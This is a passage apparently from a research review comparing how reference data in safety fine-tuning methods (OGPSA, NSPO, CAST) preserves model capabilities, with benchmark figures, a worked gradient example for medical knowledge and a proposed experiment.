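- **OGPSA.** After SFT, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.16% with only helpful answers as the reference and 3.70% with only truthful ones. With 200 school maths problems instead, it was 3.44%, and MMLU also improved slightly over ordinary SFT.
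- **NSPO.** The subject made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-7B. School maths accuracy was 83.17% with only coding examples as the reference and 82.94% with only maths examples.
- **CAST.** Using 100 school maths problems in place of MMLU questions changed which heads were best to train. In Llama, training the supposedly lowest-conflict group gave 63.40% on school maths, the worst result of the four groups, while the next group gave 83.40%.

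The first two results are encouraging because the protection extended beyond the subject of the reference data. But school maths problems don't contain the facts that SimpleQA tests, so using them as reference data may have preserved the model's tendency to answer rather than its memory of those facts.

The CAST result shows that even data from the right subject can mislead. The researchers suggest that several heads can do the same job in a chain of reasoning, so switching off one head at a time makes each look less important than it is. The method was also unstable with little data. With 100 MMLU questions as the reference, training Qwen's highest-conflict heads preserved more maths accuracy (86.80%) than training its lowest-conflict heads (80.40%).

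These experiments include no results for a narrow field such as medicine or law, where projection could increase the damage. Suppose the gradient for a medical fact is $(-1, -0.1)$, and the reference data contains only general knowledge, whose gradient is $(0.2, 1)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the original safety step raises the medical loss by 0.095. The projected step raises it by 0.104, because it avoids the direction of the general-knowledge gradient and moves further in the direction the medical fact depends on.

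Adding medical examples to the reference data would address this. Sun, Zhang and colleagues got useful protection from as few as 50 examples per reference set, so a set for one field does not need to be large. Qwen2.5-7B would suit a test of this, since Wu and colleagues' medical safety training greatly lowered its MedQA score. Repeating that training with a general reference set, and again with a medical one that shares no questions with MedQA, would show how much protection depends on which field the reference examples come from.
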